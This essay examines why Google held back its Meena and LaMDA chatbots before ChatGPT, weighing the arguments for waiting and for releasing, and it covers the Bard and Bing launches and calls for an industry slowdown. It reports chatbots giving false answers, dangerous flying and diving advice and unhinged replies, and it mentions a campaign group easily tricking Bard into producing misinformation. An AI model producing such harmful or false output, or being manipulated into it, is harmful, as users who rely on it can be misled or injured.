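Shazeer returned to Google as a technical lead of Gemini, the company's main family of AI models, a post he shared with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. Less than two years later, on 17 June 2026, he announced on X that he was joining OpenAI, whose ChatGPT competes with Gemini.

He gave almost no explanation for leaving. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quotes his statement, in which he called it "a difficult decision to move on" and said he was proud of his team at Google and looked forward to working with the people at OpenAI. Nothing in his statement suggests a dispute like the one that preceded his departure in 2021. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company's beginning. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reports that Shazeer will research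 methods for building models.

De Freitas has attracted much less attention than Shazeer. The two rejoined Google in 2024, and Google is De Freitas's last publicly reported employer. Moyo mentions him only as Shazeer's co-founder at Character.AI and does not suggest that he also moved to OpenAI.

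## The arguments for waiting and for releasing

The people involved explained their reasoning in scattered remarks, many of them made years later. Some premises in the two arguments are documented positions, stated by someone involved, and others are reconstructions, included because the argument requires them or events suggest them.

### The case for waiting

1. The chatbots failed in ways that mattered. (Documented: Google cited safety and bias in 2020, and Pichai has since made a similar claim about LaMDA.)
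2. Failures would cost more at Google's scale and under its name. (Documented: Google's spokesman and Pichai both said versions of this.)
3. More time before release would reduce the failures. (Partly documented: Google said it was improving LaMDA's safety and accuracy, but not how much improvement would be enough.)
4. The harm avoided would outweigh what people lost by not having the chatbot. (A reconstruction: Google said in 2020 that it was weighing risks and benefits, but did not publish the result.)

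Therefore Google was right to wait.

Pichai described LaMDA's failures most bluntly in April 2026, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said the version he saw inside Google was "a lot more toxic" and that the company "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". Google restricted what LaMDA could do in AI Test Kitchen because it did not yet have a complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which engineers train a model to produce more of the kind of reply that human judges prefer.

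Even granting all this, one can ask what standard the chatbot failed. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that it did not always get things right from a search perspective and had some safety issues, according to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026). Pichai likewise spoke of a "search quality bias" that gave Google a higher bar. But someone who wants to rehearse a job interview or draft a birthday poem does not need a program as accurate as Google Search. The reply is that people would have used a Google chatbot to look things up, whatever Google told them it was for. When Google did release a chatbot, its product lead, Jack Krawczyk, stressed that "Bard is not Search", as Fortune (2023) reported. Toxic replies are also a fault in any use.

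The premise about Google's scale and name combines harm to Google with harm to the public. In October 2025 Pichai said that Google had faced a greater "reputational risk", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Reputational damage harms Google, but a person who follows dangerous advice comes to the same harm whichever company's chatbot gave it, so a critic can say that Google was protecting itself and calling it caution. But Google's size affects the public too, since more people would encounter the chatbot's failures, and those who have relied on Google's answers for years may be slower to doubt a false one. Still, a company can cap the number of users, as the Meena team proposed, so the premise supports a small launch about as well as it supports no launch.

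The LaMDA paper is good evidence that further work can reduce unsafe replies. False statements were harder to reduce. In April 2023, more than three years after the Meena paper, Pichai was still calling Bard's hallucinations "expected", as Murray quotes him. Waiting can be worthwhile even if it reduces a fault without eliminating it, but the company then needs a threshold for release, because otherwise the same argument will always justify waiting longer.

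Launching early may also leave developers too little time to finish a product. In the Stanford talk in which he regretted Google's timidity about chatbots, Brin said he had made the opposite mistake with Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, by trying to sell them before they were cheap or polished enough. After a launch, he explained, outside expectations and expenses grow, and the developers have to deliver by a certain date whether or not the work is finished.

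Waiting helps only if people use the time for testing, however, and secrecy can make testing harder. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, is based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. One former employee recalled that before ChatGPT, Google's engineers could find it hard to get any access to the company's most advanced models, and often started by experimenting with other companies' models.

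The critics' strongest argument concerns what people lost while Google waited. A company hears about the people its product hurts, but not from those who would have found an unreleased product useful, because they don't know what they missed. Its managers will therefore tend to underestimate what people lose when it delays a release. Defenders of waiting can reply that Google could still launch later, as it did, but could not have undone a serious injury.

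### The case for releasing

1. People would benefit from using the chatbot. (Documented: De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that such programs would revolutionise how people searched and used computers.)
2. Public use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. (Documented: some Google employees held this view.)
3. Rivals will release similar programs anyway, so refusing prevents little harm. (A reconstruction.)
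4. Refusing drives away people who could make the system safer. (A reconstruction from the two men's departure.)

Therefore Google should have released its chatbot, at least in a limited form.

Brin argued at Stanford that AI is useful because most people do not have experts on every subject around them. He said the AI on his phone can give him a mostly decent overview even of how to design a chip. But he was describing the models of late 2025, which were far more capable than Meena or LaMDA, so his example does not show that releasing those chatbots would have brought the same benefit. A supporter of release could answer that people can enjoy a chatbot that is not an expert, as Character.AI's millions of users showed. Enjoyment is a benefit, though a smaller one than the two researchers had promised their colleagues.

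Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company should release new technology to the public as soon as possible, because feedback would improve it faster. The objection is that this makes members of the public test subjects, usually without their consent. Some faults also take months to appear. A chatbot's makers may learn that users are becoming dependent on it only after some have been harmed, as the families who sued Character.AI alleged. A trial with a few thousand informed adults would answer much of this objection. AI Test Kitchen was a step toward such a trial, but a demo limited to talking about dogs cannot reveal much about how a chatbot behaves in unrestricted conversation.

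The claim that rivals will release anyway leaves out the effect of the release itself. If a leading company launches, its competitors learn that the product is possible and that people want it, and their managers find it harder to defend a delay. A company that launches because it expects a race may therefore start one. Defenders of release can reply that this matters only if the rivals would otherwise have waited. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 before the Meena paper appeared, and it went on building larger models without needing Google's example.

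The LaMDA paper gives some support to the premise about staff. De Freitas and Shazeer contributed to the work that made the chatbot's replies safer, and Google lost them. But Character.AI's later troubles give little reason to assume that they would have prioritized safety. Releasing can also drive people away. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, said he left Google in February 2023, as it hurried to launch Bard, because it would not engage with ethical problems directly. A policy of releasing also did not keep Shazeer, who left for OpenAI in 2026 while he was helping to lead Gemini, which was already open to the public. He gave almost no reason, so his second departure is weak evidence either way.

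### ChatGPT, Bard and Bing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Elad Gil, who interviewed Pichai on Cheeky Pint with John Collison, remembered it as "a little bit of a buried launch" in the week of Thanksgiving. (PPC Land attributes the phrase to Pichai, but the transcript attributes it to Gil.) The launch confirmed that a rival would release a chatbot whether or not Google did.

It also confirmed the main objection to that argument, because Google sped up. In December its leaders declared a "code red". Employees told Bloomberg that the leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an experiment. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, then told the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Gennai said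 engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but on fairness "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" and that could be enough.

The evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's standards is stronger than the evidence that it changed Google's timing. Bard opened in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT. In October 2025, Pichai guessed that Google would otherwise have launched a few months after OpenAI, but in April 2026 he put it at about nine months. ChatGPT hardly changed the date if the first estimate is right, but brought Google's launch forward by about five months if the second is.

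Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Fox Business notes that both companies' previews contained factual errors. In Google's more famous error, a promotional example showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion on the day the mistake came to light. Investors may also have been worried about Microsoft's progress, but the episode supports the claim that errors were unusually expensive under Google's name. It does not show comparable harm to the public, since misattributing a photograph harms hardly anyone.

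Google's own staff found more serious faults. When the company asked employees to try Bard before its release, one called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. At a staff meeting shortly afterwards, a worker described the AI launch as a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, saying Google had been working on AI for a long time, according to Fortune (2023).

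People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles. Some employees thought the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

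These accounts weaken the claim that only public use reveals important faults. Google's staff found dangerous ones in a few weeks, and the harder problem was deciding what to do about them. Public use did reveal more, since in April the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that it could easily trick Bard into producing misinformation. A defender of waiting would also expect injuries, but the Bloomberg report documents failures and lowered standards for launching without describing anyone who was hurt by following Bard's advice.

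Bing is a better example of learning from the public. Users who pushed Microsoft's chatbot to its limits that February got inaccurate, disturbing and sometimes unhinged replies. Microsoft shortened the conversations it allowed, to make aggressive or creepy answers less likely, and kept the service open, whereas in 2016 it had withdrawn Tay altogether. This suggests that a large company can survive an embarrassing launch and fix at least part of the problem quickly. The users' complaints mattered because Microsoft had tested the chatbot and still launched it without a limit on conversation length.

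### Why these events do not settle the question about 2020

None of this shows what would have happened if Google had released Meena in January 2020. Meena was much smaller than the models behind the chatbots of 2023, and its published tests did not measure safety. It might have given worse replies but done less damage, because it was less convincing and fewer people would have thought to ask it for medical or flying advice.

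Google also released Bard in a hurry, after a popular rival had opened to the public. In 2020 it could have run a small trial at its own pace, which is closer to what the Meena team wanted. Bard's mistakes may therefore show the effects of haste rather than how an early launch would have gone.

Releasing Meena could have made rivals move faster or more cautiously. If it had succeeded, the chatbot race might have started almost three years sooner, with less safety research to draw on. A humiliating failure might have made Google and others more cautious, as Tay's did. The events of 2022 and 2023 are consistent with both possibilities. Choosing between them would require knowing how Meena behaved under provocation and how close OpenAI was to its own launch, and there is little public information about either.

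### Later judgements

Pichai has defended the decision while giving OpenAI credit for going first. In October 2025 he argued that releasing Google's chatbot before ChatGPT would have carried a lot of risk, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He said ChatGPT's launch excited him because he knew "the window had shifted", meaning the public would now accept products it might have rejected before. This is a coherent defence of launching Bard after refusing to launch LaMDA, though it is also convenient for him because it justifies both decisions.

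He was a little more self-critical in April 2026. He said Google had "conceived the product" but may have missed a signal that OpenAI could see through its work with GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers. Successive language models were improving more noticeably at writing code than at conversation. On this account, Google delayed partly because it misjudged how fast the technology was improving, rather than out of caution about safety.

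Brin has been harsher. He said Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting, and called OpenAI's decision to press ahead "a super smart insight". Nemade, the former product manager who had explained the refusal to release Meena, told Bloomberg in 2023 that he saw "some positive changes coming out of 'code red'". Shazeer's complaint about "brand risk" also dates from 2023.

In 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a former DeepMind engineer who now leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, blamed commercial interest for Google's decision not to release an internal chatbot called LMChat. Jay (2026), in *赛博义父Tibo爆料*, an article in the Chinese technology press, quotes his posts, which describe LMChat as ChatGPT a year early. Sottiaux wrote that Google was too nervous to release it and barred DeepMind from launching products that might hurt Google's business. He says he was on the team, which makes him one of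 the few named witnesses for the theory that Google was protecting its search business. But he works for a competitor of Google, the article is a secondhand account, and it does not establish how LMChat was related to LaMDA.

Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work* that ChatGPT caught Google off guard, but that the company has been gaining ground. The article adds that some independent evaluators gave high marks to a version of Gemini 4 that Google released in November 2026. This counts against the view that waiting was a commercial disaster, though whether the public was better off for it is a separate question.

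### Waiting alone and waiting together

Google could withhold only its own chatbots. Once OpenAI released one, people faced many of the risks that had worried Google.

The reasoning changes if rivals can decide together. Suppose, with invented scores, that two companies each get 3 if both wait and 1 if both launch. If only one launches, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. When they decide separately, each does better by launching whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore launch and get 1, although they could each have got 3 by agreeing to wait. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies whose employees wanted a slowdown but said that no company could risk slowing down alone.

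If the scores are roughly right, the expectation that rivals will release anyway gives a company acting alone a reason to launch, and all the companies a reason to want an agreement. The agreement would have to include everyone able to launch, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying. Otherwise, a company that waited would be in the same position as Google.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models, and that Altman and Google DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, backed him the same day. The companies signed a voluntary accord later that month, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported in December that there were still no new laws or real enforcement.
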